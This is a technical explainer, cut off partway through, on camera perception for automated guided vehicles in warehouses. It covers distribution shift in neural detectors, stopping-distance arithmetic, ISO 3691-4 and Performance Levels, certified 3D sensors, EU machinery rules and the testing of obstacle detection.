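# Camera-based perception for automated guided vehicles in warehouses and the distribution shifts they face

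## How cameras guide warehouse vehicles, and what distribution shift is

Driverless vehicles have carried goods around factories and warehouses since the 1950s, when Barrett Electronics of Illinois introduced a tow truck that followed a wire in the floor. Many of today's vehicles use cameras instead of a wire, or alongside one. Software turns the images into a position on a map, a warning that somebody is standing in the aisle, or the outline of a pallet. Much of this software learns from example images and is dependable on images that resemble them. But the cameras keep capturing images that do not, because stock moves, sunlight reaches the dock doors, or a contractor leaves a ladder in the aisle. *Distribution shift* is this mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

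"Automated guided vehicle" (AGV) can mean any driverless industrial vehicle that carries goods, but in the narrow sense it means one that follows fixed routes. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own path around obstacles. In *Camera-Based Perception under Domain Shifts*, Brorsson (2025) observed at a Volvo truck plant in Gothenburg that changing an AGV's routes is cumbersome, so the AGVs there do the transport jobs that will stay the same for a long time and people on forklifts do the rest. If somebody steps in front of an AGV, the American standard B56.5 requires it to stop but allows it to continue by itself along the same path once the way is clear, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. An AMR can look for a way around the person. The international safety standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4:2023,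 covers both kinds of vehicle, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

### Three jobs for a camera

A vehicle first has to find its position. The simplest method uses printed markers at surveyed spots. The software recognises a marker's pattern and works out the camera's position from the marker's size and slant in the image. Without markers, a vehicle can use visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a rack upright or the edge of a sign, and follows them from frame to frame. It then calculates together where the points are in space and how the camera moved among them. The points become the map, so this works best when they stay put. In *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025) list moving objects, clutter and frequent layout changes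 as the conditions in which SLAM gets worse.

Cameras also detect obstacles. The software may recognize specific objects, such as people, forklifts and pallets, or only separate free floor from everything else. A separate safety sensor usually triggers the emergency stop, but the camera can detect objects outside that sensor's coverage and distinguish a person from a post.

Picking up a load demands the most precision. A forklift has to fit two forks into two openings in the side of a pallet, and docking at a charger or a conveyor is a similar problem. Sutar, Maheshwari and Mittal (2025), in *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments*, cite an earlier system that located pallets to about 2 cm and 1° of rotation, which they consider practical for lining up a forklift. Their own system uses one ordinary camera and reached up to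 95% accuracy on pallets but only 72% on the openings, which are small, often partly covered and easily confused with shadows.

Most vehicles carry their cameras on board. The Volvo vehicles that Brorsson and colleagues describe carry none. Fifteen cameras in the factory ceiling, most of them about 8 m up, watch the whole area in which six vehicles deliver mufflers to the assembly line, a drive of 150 m among forklifts and pedestrians. Once a second, each camera sends a high-resolution image in which software finds the 10 cm marker on top of each vehicle; between these fixes the vehicle tracks its own movement by its motors. Ten times a second, each camera also sends a small image in which a neural network separates obstacles from free floor, and the result goes into a map of 5 × 5 cm cells, each either free or occupied. (The paper calls these vehicles AMRs, though they keep to a road network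 that engineers drew by hand and wait at an obstacle instead of driving round it. The two names blur in practice.)

A ceiling camera can see behind a stack of crates that would block the view from the vehicle. But Brorsson reports from the same plant that the ceiling cameras had trouble with small objects and objects that look like the floor, and could not guarantee a reliable view of the area right around a vehicle. He suggests combining ceiling and on-board sensors.

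### How a camera yields a distance

Each pixel in an ordinary camera image records the colour of the first surface along a ray leaving the lens in a particular direction. A point at sideways offset X and depth Z appears at horizontal image position u = f·X/Z + c, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. A point with twice the offset and twice the depth lands on the same pixel, so one image does not determine depth, which has to come from other information.

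One option is a neural network that estimates depth from a single image, using regularities in its training data. Another is to assume that the object stands on a flat floor and calculate where the ray meets the floor. This takes little computation and is often accurate, but it goes wrong for anything that overhangs. If a camera is 1 m above the floor and the edge of a load juts out 2 m ahead at a height of 0.5 m, the ray through that edge reaches the floor at 4 m, so the software places the edge at twice its true distance. Mounting the camera higher reduces the error. If a ceiling camera is 8 m up and a 1 m tall crate stands 3 m to one side, the software places the top of the crate at 3.4 m. Brorsson and colleagues consider this error in their map modest and accept it.

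Depth cameras measure the distance. There are three common types:

- A **stereo camera** has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, the disparity d. With the lenses a distance B apart, the depth is Z = f·B/d. If f is 600 pixels and B is 10 cm, a point 3 m away shifts by 20 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel moves the answer by about 16 cm. At 6 m the shift is only 10 pixels and the same error costs 67 cm. The method also needs something to match, which a blank wall or a clean, uniform floor may not offer.
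- A **projected-pattern camera** replaces one of the lenses with a projector, which throws a known pattern, usually of infrared dots or stripes, onto the scene. The geometry is the same as for stereo, but the pattern supplies the texture that a blank surface lacks. The camera has to be able to pick out the pattern against the other light in the building.
- A **time-of-flight camera** sends out its own light and measures how long it takes to come back. Light covers 3 m and the return trip in 20 billionths of a second, so many of these cameras do not time a pulse at all: they make the light flicker at a fixed rate and measure how far the returning flicker lags behind. The lag repeats. At 20 million flickers a second it starts again every 7.5 m, and an object at 8 m gives the same reading as one at half a metre unless the camera checks with a second rate.

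### From pixels to "person", "pallet" or "free floor"

The vehicle also has to identify objects in the image, such as people. Most current systems do this with a neural network, commonly a convolutional one. The image is a grid of numbers, and the network slides small filters across it. Each filter is a patch of adjustable numbers that gives a high output wherever the image beneath it matches some pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The outputs form new grids, and more filters run over those. After many layers, the outputs respond to larger arrangements, such as the row of openings in a pallet or a head above a pair of shoulders. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Brorsson notes that they can be better at capturing the scene as a whole but typically need larger training sets.

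The network's output depends on the task. A *detector* produces boxes. In the design that Sutar and colleagues describe, the network divides the image into a coarse grid and gives seven numbers for each cell: the centre, width and height of a possible box (four numbers), a score for whether there is any object at all, and a score each for "pallet" and "pallet hole". The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Detectors often put several overlapping boxes on one object, so a further step keeps only the best. If the threshold is 0.5 and a half-hidden person scores 0.4, the software discards that person's box and the route planner never receives it.

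A *segmentation network* assigns a class to every pixel in an image. It shrinks the image through successive layers to gather context, then builds it back up to full size and computes the probability of each class for each pixel. Each pixel gets the most probable class. The Volvo network uses two classes, obstacle and free floor.

Nobody writes the filters by hand. People collect images, draw the correct boxes or colour in the correct pixels, and a training program adjusts the network's numbers, often millions of them, to reduce its average error on these examples:

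average error = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ its correct label, f(xᵢ) the network's output, and L a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. With enough varied examples, a well-trained network also does well on new images of the same kind. The formula has no term for other kinds of images, so training does not directly constrain the network's output on them, and we cannot tell from the training error whether that output is right.

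The network's own confidence score is not a reliable warning either. The network has a fixed list of classes, so it assigns the pixels of an unlisted object to one of the listed classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known consequence: networks assign objects of unknown kinds to known classes with high confidence. A detector may instead draw no box around the unknown object.

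Sutar and colleagues used 1,694 images for their pallet detector, of which 1,523 came from a public image platform and 171 from a real warehouse. They split the images into training, validation and test sets and added artificial variation, including flips, zoom of up to 19% and slight blur. The 95% figure for pallets therefore describes performance on this collection, which came mostly from the public platform. It is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a particular cold store with blue plastic pallets.

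### Distribution shift, with notation

Each training example pairs an image x with its correct label y. These pairs are a sample from a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination occurs. While the vehicle is running, its images and their correct labels come from a distribution Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. If they are the same, the error on held-out test images is a fair estimate of the error in service. Developers commonly assume that P and Q are the same, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

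They can differ in more than one way, because a joint distribution has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x), the marginal distribution of x, describes how often each kind of image occurs. P(y | x) is the labelling rule, which determines the correct label for a given image.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule for labelling them does not: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose that a developer collected all the training images on overcast days, and in October the low sun shines through an open dock door and lays a white stripe across the floor. A person standing in the stripe should still be labelled a person, but the detector may miss them because the network only approximates the labelling rule, and training fitted that approximation where P(x) supplied examples. Changes in the vehicle can also cause covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and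 Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, name blurred images and a worn camera mounting that vibrates among the causes.

In **semantic shift**, the images contain kinds of things that were absent from the training data, so some label y has P(y) = 0 and Q(y) > 0. The contractor's stepladder is an example if the training data held people, forklifts and pallets but no ladders. The network could not label it correctly because "ladder" is not on its list of classes. If the list has only two classes and one is "obstacle", a correct label does exist, and on a strict reading of the symbols the ladder is a case of covariate shift. For somebody testing a vehicle, it is more useful to call it semantic shift with either list, because the network has had no examples of ladders.

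Both shifts can happen at once, as when a ladder is in the white stripe by the dock door. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes.

The words are less settled than the mathematics, which matters to anyone comparing two suppliers' safety documents. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for two things: a *label shift*, where a new class appears, and a *concept shift*, where the definition of an existing label changes. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call an object of an unknown class a "novelty", and keep "semantic shift" for known classes with unusual attributes or in unusual situations, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images date from summer. Applied to a warehouse, the definitions give different names to the same event:

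| Event | Yang and colleagues | Hodge and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun through the dock door | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| A ladder, with no ladders in the training data | semantic shift | semantic shift (label shift) | novelty |
| A worker in a padded cold-store suit, with only ordinary workwear in the training data | covariate shift | covariate shift | semantic shift |
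| Loose stretch film now counts as an obstacle, after labellers had marked it as free floor | neither | semantic shift (concept shift) | neither |

An input that lies outside the training distribution is *out of distribution* (OOD), and OOD detection means trying to flag such inputs while the vehicle is running. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so an OOD input is not necessarily dangerous. An OOD input can also fall within the vehicle's operating conditions, the written limits within which it has been shown to work. Hodge and colleagues point out that a situation can be well inside those limits and still be rare in the training data. For example, a dock door in low sun is an ordinary sight in a warehouse, but the training data may include hardly any pictures of it.

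### What an average leaves out

Test data tend to have the same gaps as training data, since the same people usually collect both in the same way. Even when the difficult images are in the test set, a single overall figure can make them disappear. *Recall* is the share of the people actually present that a detector finds. Suppose that a detector has a recall of 99% in 98% of the frames, and of 80% in the 2% that the vehicle takes near a sunlit dock door. If every frame contains one person, the overall recall is

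0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.9702 + 0.0160 = 0.9862

or 98.6%. That looks like a detector with an error rate slightly above 1%. At the dock door it misses one person in five, twenty times the rate elsewhere. Out of 10,000 frames it misses 138 people, and 40 of them are in the 200 frames by the door. A detector that found nobody at all there would still score 97.0%.

The average also depends on where the vehicle goes. If the warehouse changes its routes so that the vehicle takes 20% of its frames by the sunlit door, overall recall falls to 95.2%, although the detector and each kind of image stay the same. This change in proportions is also covariate shift. The separate recall figures, 99% and 80%, do not change with the route, and anyone judging the vehicle especially needs the second. Measuring it well takes deliberate effort, because only 20 frames in a test set of 1,000 come from the door,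 and finding 16 people out of 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If all 20 frames show the same person during a single pass of the vehicle, the estimate is even less certain.

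## What the camera is relied on for, and how its errors cause collisions

A detector that misses one person in five beside a sunlit dock door may cause only a few awkward manoeuvres, or it may break someone's leg, depending on what else can stop the vehicle. Before looking at any test result, whoever puts the vehicle into service therefore has to establish whether the camera only helps it navigate or whether people depend on the camera for protection.

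### Navigation aid or protection

On most vehicles today, a safety laser scanner protects people. It monitors a protective field in the direction of travel and triggers the brakes when anything enters the field. The camera's output goes to the route planner, which slows the vehicle or steers it around an obstacle. If the camera misses a person, the scanner should still stop the vehicle.

*Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the German safety-equipment maker Pilz, describes a vehicle travelling along an aisle when a person steps out. If the person stands in the middle, the vehicle cannot pass with 500 mm to spare, and the safety stop has to work. If the person stands to one side, the obstacle-avoidance software can find a way past, though the vehicle may have to slow down and shrink its protective field. If that path leaves only 100 to 500 mm between the vehicle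 and the wall, the strip needs warning signs and the vehicle is limited to 1.2 m/s. Pilz marks the avoidance software as "non safety rated", and the safety stop has to work even if the software fails to find a way past.

In this example, the safety stop and navigation are separate functions that use the same laser scanner. A camera can also serve both functions.

People can come to depend on a camera for safety without anybody having decided that they should. For example, a supplier may describe the camera as a navigation aid when it is the only sensor on the vehicle that can detect the raised forks of a parked forklift. A worker standing beside those forks then depends on the camera for protection. A buyer can find such cases by listing the objects a vehicle might hit and which devices would stop the vehicle for each one. If the camera is the only device listed for an object, its errors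 on that object are safety errors.

### What a flat laser beam misses

A common type of safety scanner sweeps its beam through a single horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It can detect a leg, a ladder or a new kind of crate without recognising it, provided the object crosses the plane and reflects enough light. A change of stock therefore affects a scanner much less than it affects a trained network.

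A scanner can miss objects above its beam, such as table tops, raised loads and the tail lift of a lorry, or below it, such as a fork tip near the floor. AUVA's *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), guidance from the Austrian accident insurer, recommends three-dimensional obstacle detection wherever forklifts share the space, because of collisions with raised loads.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s with a protective field 1.9 m long, which gives it enough room to stop. A forklift stands ahead, its raised forks extending 1.2 m from its body towards the vehicle. The scanner detects the body, but not the forks, at 1.9 m, when the fork tips are only 0.7 m away. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the vehicle covers 0.45 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.25 m for braking. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it hits the tips at 1.3 m/s, even though the scanner and brakes have worked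 as specified.

The official test objects share this bias towards the floor. *Sicherheitsbezogenes Sensorsystem für fahrerlose Transportfahrzeuge* (Korte, 2020), a paper from the University of Stuttgart, reports that the older European standard tests person detection with two cylinders, one the size of a standing person's lower leg and one the size of a person lying down. Its successor treats person detection the same way. Korte cites other researchers who want the standards to add kneeling, sitting and crouching people, as well as objects that hang into the path. The American standard B56.5 already has a third test object, which represents obstacles in general.

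A three-dimensional sensor can still miss low objects. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), published by the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the zone must not reach the floor, or the device would register the floor as an obstacle, and that measuring errors make some clearance necessary. The document discusses a fixed robot, but the same problem applies to a vehicle, which may rely on the camera and its trained network to detect objects in the lowest few centimetres.

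### A missed obstacle

A vehicle needs room to stop, and most of the harm from a missed obstacle comes from using up that room. If v is the speed, t the reaction time of the sensor, computer and brakes together, and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², this gives 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 m, or about 1.58 m. Suppose that the camera first detects an obstacle at 1.2 m. The vehicle uses 0.45 m of that before it starts to slow down, which leaves 0.75 m for braking. Its speed on contact is

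√(v² − 2a·0.75) = √(2.25 − 1.5) ≈ 0.87 m/s

It still has a third of its original kinetic energy. To stop within 1.2 m, it would have needed a speed of about 1.27 m/s or less.

The result depends heavily on braking. AUVA gives a usual top speed of about 2 m/s, with gentle braking of around 0.5 m/s². The table uses the same reaction time throughout.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | If the camera first detects the obstacle at 1.2 m |
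|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.80 m | stops with 0.40 m to spare |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.58 m | hits it at 0.87 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 2.70 m | hits it at 1.22 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.60 m | hits it at 1.67 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 4.60 m | hits it at 1.84 m/s |

These figures are for a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the vehicle in the worked example at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed DGUV uses in its calculations, would cover another 2.9 m in the 1.8 s the vehicle takes to stop.

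A late detection is thus often as bad as none, and single-image recall does not show how late a detection comes. If a person comes into view at 3 m, the vehicle in the example has 1.42 m in which to detect them and still stop in time. At ten images a second it moves 15 cm between images, so the detector gets about nine attempts. If recall were 80% and misses were independent, the chance of nine misses in a row would be 0.2⁹, about one in two million. But misses are seldom independent. If the detector misses a person because they are wearing pale clothes in a white stripe of sunlight, the next image shows the same clothes in the same stripe. At the other extreme, the detector finds four people out of five in every image and never finds the fifth. Its recall is still 80%, but the vehicle hits one person in five unless something else stops it. To judge the risk of collision, a reader of a test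 report therefore needs the distance at which the detector first found each person and the number of people it never found.

### One fault on every pass

Errors are also not independent between vehicles. Vehicles that run the same trained network share its blind spots, whereas a broken brake cable affects only one vehicle. If the network tends to miss people at a dock door in low sun, six vehicles that each pass the door ten times an hour will make 30 passes in half an hour of those conditions, and each pass is another chance to miss someone standing there. The same conditions can recur on the next clear day, when the sun returns to almost the same angle.

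Duplicate equipment gives little protection against this kind of fault. A second camera helps if the first one breaks. If both send their images to copies of the same network, both copies may overlook the same object. Korte built a demonstrator with more variety: a time-of-flight camera and an ordinary camera each look for people, a laser scanner and the time-of-flight camera both measure distance, and the computers compare their results to reveal a sensor that has failed. This is a better arrangement, but two networks trained on similar pictures of standing people can still agree that there is nobody kneeling on the floor. (The demonstrator used a games-console camera, a webcam and software that Korte considers unsuitable for real safety functions, so it tests the idea and not a product.)

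### A false obstacle

A network can also detect an object that is not there, for example by mistaking a patch of sunlight for a box. The vehicle then brakes, which may topple its load. Pilz lists the stability of the load in hard safety stops among the risks that the site operator has to assess. A loose stack 2 m high and 0.4 m deep, measured along the direction of travel, begins to tip when the vehicle slows at more than about g × 0.4/2.0, or 2 m/s². Routine braking at 1 m/s² does not tip the stack, but an abrupt stop may throw it into the aisle.

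Even a gentle stop blocks the way. If a vehicle that waits for obstacles to leave mistakes a patch of sunlight for one, it will stay stopped until the sun moves, and the vehicles behind it will queue. AUVA warns that large fleets get into traffic jams even without such errors, and Pilz says that a vehicle must not stop in front of an emergency exit.

Even a low rate of false detections per image can cause enough false stops to be a serious nuisance. At ten images a second, a vehicle processes 576,000 images in a 16-hour day. If one in 100,000 produces a false obstacle, the vehicle stops without cause about six times a day. A developer can filter out many of these false obstacles by requiring detections in three consecutive images, but waiting for the two extra images delays every genuine stop by 0.2 s, in which a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.3 m. Raising the detector's threshold also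 removes some false stops, but it makes the detector miss some half-hidden people. A supplier who quotes a low rate of false stops should therefore also quote the detection distance at the same setting.

The worst effect of false stops may be on the staff. DGUV reports on experiments in which people worked in virtual reality beside a robot guarded by a three-dimensional sensor. Some participants kept well clear of the detection zone. Others took shorter routes and accepted that they would trigger it, as long as this did not slow them down much. DGUV regards unwanted triggering as an incentive to tamper with the protection. The experiments simulated an assembly station, not a warehouse, but a shift leader with blocked vehicles and a lorry waiting has the same incentive. False stops can therefore lead to missed obstacles later, if someone switches off the detection or habitually presses "resume"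 without looking.

### A wrong position

In the simplest case, a position error makes the vehicle drive where nobody expects it. If its position estimate is 20 cm too far left, it steers 20 cm too far right, and a 50 cm gap between its right side and the racking shrinks to 30 cm. The effect of an error in direction grows with distance, so an error of one degree puts the vehicle 17 cm off its path after 10 m. The scanner may still stop the vehicle for somebody directly ahead, but it may not help a person whom the vehicle's side is about to squeeze against a rack. Near a load, the same error sends a fork into the pallet or the upright instead of the opening.

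Camera errors can also cause harm in a less obvious way, by affecting the scanner's protective field. A vehicle picking up a pallet has to drive up to an object that would normally trigger a stop, so its control system shrinks or switches off part of the field at the pick-up point. Engineers call this muting. If the control system uses a camera-based position to decide when to mute, an error in that position can switch off the protection in an open aisle. People's safety then depends partly on the camera, even though the scanner does all the detecting.

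Standards writers are starting to address this problem. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published a draft revision of ISO 3691-4 in June 2026. One annex covers muting based on a combination of where the vehicle is, which object is in front of it and whether an object is there at all. Another covers vehicles that use their position to keep clear of walls and racks, and includes a heading for map errors. The draft may change before the final version is published.

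### What ISO 3691-4 requires

The first edition of ISO 3691-4 appeared in 2020 and replaced the European standard EN 1525 of 1997. Under EN 1525, the person-detection system only had to produce a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the vehicle. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, explains that the vehicle now has to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. An assessor therefore has to test the whole chain from the sensor to the tyres, because a vehicle with a perfect detector can still fail the requirement if it slides on a wet floor.

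The word "stationary" limits the requirement: TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the vehicle or step sideways into its path as outside the scope of the 2020 edition. A vehicle can therefore meet the requirement and still hit somebody who walks out from between two racks. The site has to deal with that risk by other means, such as mirrors, barriers or a lower speed at corners.

Half of the job lies in preparing the building. In the 2023 edition, ISO (2023) states that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on safety, and makes an annex on preparing it a binding part of the standard. The annex divides the floor into zones:

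- An **operating zone** is any defined area in which a vehicle operates.
- An **operating hazard zone** is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, for instance because there is little room beside the vehicle or because the vehicle is transferring a load.
- A **restricted zone** is enclosed to prevent unauthorised people from entering.
- A **confined zone** is enclosed to prevent anybody from entering.

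A vehicle's speed limit depends on the clearance around it and on whether person detection is active. TÜV Rheinland reproduces a line of the 2020 table that covers places with more than 500 mm of space on both sides of the vehicle and ahead of it. The vehicle may travel there at its full rated speed while person detection is active. If the detection is muted, the place becomes an operating hazard zone with floor markings or extra warnings, and the limit falls to 0.3 m/s.

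Changes in a warehouse can also make its zone plan obsolete. Planners may have approved full speed for an aisle with a 60 cm gap, but if somebody parks a row of pallets along it and the gap shrinks to 30 cm, that speed is too fast. The vehicle may still drive at it even if its software works perfectly. Pilz also points out that the protective equipment may be unable to detect some objects in a building, a problem that only somebody who knows the building can discover. The company that uses the vehicles, not only the manufacturer, is responsible for a safe workplace.

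ISO 3691-4 excludes the additional hazards of extreme climates and freezer operation, and TÜV Rheinland gives 5 °C as the lowest normal indoor temperature. A manufacturer who cites the standard for a vehicle in a freezer at −25 °C has to show an additional risk assessment.

### Performance Levels, and what they leave out

ISO 3691-4 assigns a minimum Performance Level (PL) to each safety function. TÜV Rheinland counts 27 of these functions in the 2020 edition. The levels come from ISO 13849-1 and correspond to ranges for the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to work when needed. The examples in the last column are from Pilz and TÜV Rheinland.

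| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Functions for which ISO 3691-4:2020 sets this minimum |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none among the examples |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | parking brake control, load handling |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | overspeed detection, hold-to-run control in manual mode |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | person detection, braking control, emergency stop |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | none among the examples |

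Fifty vehicles that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 300,000 hours annually. At the upper limit for PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours, the person-detection function would fail dangerously on one of them about every three years and four months. Such a failure would injure someone only if a person were in the vehicle's way.

Misuraca's thesis on the design of an AGV safety system describes the factors that determine a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1. Engineers estimate the average time before each component fails dangerously and the share of such failures that the system's own checks detect. They also look for common causes that could disable two channels at once and consider the architecture. An architecture often used for PL d has two channels that check each other, so that a single fault does not disable the protection. The standard also sets rules for developing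 the software to prevent programming errors.

All this works well for a light barrier or a laser scanner, whose task is simple to state and whose dangerous failures come mostly from equipment faults. A trained network can fail even when all the hardware works correctly, for example by labelling an unfamiliar stepladder as free floor. The self-checks detect no fault, and a second channel with the same network gives the same wrong result. The failure rate excludes such errors because it is calculated from component failures.

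Measuring the network's failure rate directly, to compare it with the table, would take years. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, an operator would need about three million hours without one, which would take the fleet of fifty vehicles ten years. The result would hold only for the conditions of those ten years, so the failure rate would be uncertain again if a new kind of packaging were introduced later.

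The established standards for protective sensors avoid the difficulty by requiring the device to detect a physical test piece, not to recognise an object. For scanning devices that monitor a volume, IEC 61496-3 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2025) specifies the shapes of the test pieces and a minimum reflectivity. IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers protective devices that use stereo cameras, and also includes test pieces and fault detection. This approach suits a stereo camera that stops the vehicle for any solid object in a given space, but it is poorly suited to a network that stops the vehicle for "person" and not for "shadow", because no cylindrical test piece can represent everything that people might wear or carry.

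Some newer documents address recognition. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* includes classifying people as distinct from other objects. DGUV's *GS-BAU-71* (2026), a German test principle for construction machinery in force since February 2026, covers visual systems that distinguish people from objects by their shape. Its test obstacle is a cylinder 40 to 50 cm wide and 80 to 100 cm high, with no requirement for the surface. Such tests set a common minimum, but trials with the objects of a particular warehouse are still needed because a network can pass on a plain cylinder and fail on a person carrying a carton.

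### Two certified sensors and a computing platform

Manufacturers have begun to offer three-dimensional sensors with a Performance Level (PL). SICK (2022), a German sensor maker, presented its safeVisionary2 as the first time-of-flight camera with PL c. It has a safety range of 2 m, and SICK recommends it for detecting obstacles above the plane of a laser scanner and for guarding the sides of a vehicle as it turns. ISO 3691-4 requires the higher PL d for detecting people in the vehicle's path, so the camera supplements a scanner but does not replace it.

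The camera's range also limits the vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and AUVA's figure for gentle braking, 0.5 m/s², a vehicle can stop within 2 m only if it travels at 1.27 m/s or less, before any allowance for measuring errors. The PL c rating applies to the camera's safety function. SICK also supplies the camera's measurements over a network connection for navigation, but the rating does not extend to pallet-recognition software that uses them.

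The Norwegian company Sonair announced on 30 June 2026 that its ADAR One sensor had been certified to PL d. The sensor uses ultrasound instead of a camera and locates objects in three dimensions from the echoes, up to 5 m away and across a field of 180° by 180°. *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, in New Equipment Digest, gives a dangerous-failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, near the better end of PL d. Under the same assumptions as before, a range of 5 m would allow a speed of about 2.1 m/s. The title's claim of a first leaves out SICK's camera. Sonair's chief executive claims only that this is the first such certificate for a three-dimensional sensor that uses sound instead of light.

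Ultrasound is attractive for a site with changing light because low sun does not disturb it. Sonair intends the sensor as an independent layer beneath the cameras, which continue to recognise pallets and plan routes. If the camera mislabels a ladder, the ultrasonic sensor can still detect it from its echo, without identifying it. The certificate does not show which objects in a particular building return a weak echo, so the buyer still has to test them.

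NVIDIA is attempting something more ambitious with Halos for Robotics, a computing platform launched in June 2026 on which developers can build safety functions that use trained networks. It combines a processor, IGX Thor, with an operating system and example applications. The processor includes a physically separate "safety island" with its own power supply and clock, which can react when the main part malfunctions. One example application uses cameras in the building to control the vehicles, much as the Volvo plant does, but the application's purpose is safety. Agility, which makes a humanoid robot, is putting the platform into its system for detecting people.

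These are NVIDIA's own statements about its product, which it supports with figures such as 18,000 engineering years spent on vehicle safety and more than 22,000 safety monitors. The figures relate to whether the computer runs a network correctly and detects its own faults, but they are not evidence that the network recognises a person behind a stack of blue crates. At launch, the operating system was in early access, and NVIDIA described its robotics middleware as not yet available for safety applications.

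### The law on learned safety functions

In the European Union, an automated guided vehicle counts as a machine, so the manufacturer has to assess its risks and attach the CE mark. AUVA notes that the same basic requirements apply with or without artificial intelligence. It also says a learned controller can increase the risk of a collision by making the vehicle drive faster, accelerate harder, change direction suddenly, or enter places without enough room.

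Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the old Machinery Directive and is more explicit about machine learning. According to its text as corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. A machine of this kind must stay within its defined task and space, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record the data behind its safety decisions and keep them for a year. A buyer with a delivery date near the changeover should check the consolidated text for amendments.

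The term "self-evolving" clearly applies to a warehouse camera's neural network if the network keeps learning during use, but less clearly if it was trained at the factory and has not changed since, as is the case for most detectors. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which interpretation it uses and whether an independent body has examined the network or only the electronics around it.

The detailed technical rules are not yet final. DIN's draft revision of ISO 3691-4 contains a table that relates its clauses to the new regulation. ISO and IEC have been working on TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and artificial intelligence that applies to learned functions in general. NVIDIA, which convenes the work, called it "an emerging standard" at the launch of Halos. A supplier who cites TS 22440 should therefore state which version it used.

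### What an accident report has to contain

DGUV names collisions with people and other traffic as the primary hazard of driverless vehicles on company premises. A count of these collisions alone would not show how many were caused by camera errors. If a vehicle is reported to have struck a worker, the cause could be a missed detection, a muted scanner, a wrong position estimate, a worn brake or a person who stepped out too late for any vehicle to stop.

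To tell these apart, an investigator needs the images from the last few seconds, the network's output for each image, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the state of the protective field and the time of the brake command. If the images show the worker at 3 m but the network drew its first box at 1.2 m, the records show that detection was late, and the investigator can calculate the impact speed from the stopping-distance formula. If the vehicle has overwritten the images before the investigation, the investigator cannot determine whether the camera was at fault. It is best to specify in the purchase contract how long the vehicle keeps these data and who may read them.

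## Testing detection of unfamiliar obstacles

To find detection weaknesses before they cause a collision, testers must place difficult objects in the vehicle's path and record what it detects. They can't test every object that might turn up on a warehouse floor, but cameras miss objects for only a handful of reasons, and a test can cover those.

### Why a camera misses an obstacle

Some obstacles are too small in the image to detect reliably. With a focal length of 600 pixels, as in the earlier stereo example, an object of height h at distance Z appears 600·h/Z pixels tall. At 3 m, a fork tip 5 cm thick is 10 pixels tall, and the front edge of a pallet board 1.6 cm thick is about 3. A lashing strap has almost no height, so the camera captures only its upper surface, at a shallow angle. From 0.5 m above the floor, a strap 5 cm wide lying across the path 3 m ahead appears less than 2 pixels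 tall. If the network shrinks the image eightfold, the strap's height is a fraction of one grid cell.

Overhanging loads often cover many pixels, but the camera may point too low to see them. In *Performance Measurements of a 3D Imager and Color Camera Viewing Forklift Tines*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bostelman and Shackleford (2008) tilted a time-of-flight camera until the top edge of its view met the floor 6 m ahead. This kept bright reflectors out of the image, but it also excluded anything higher than the camera.

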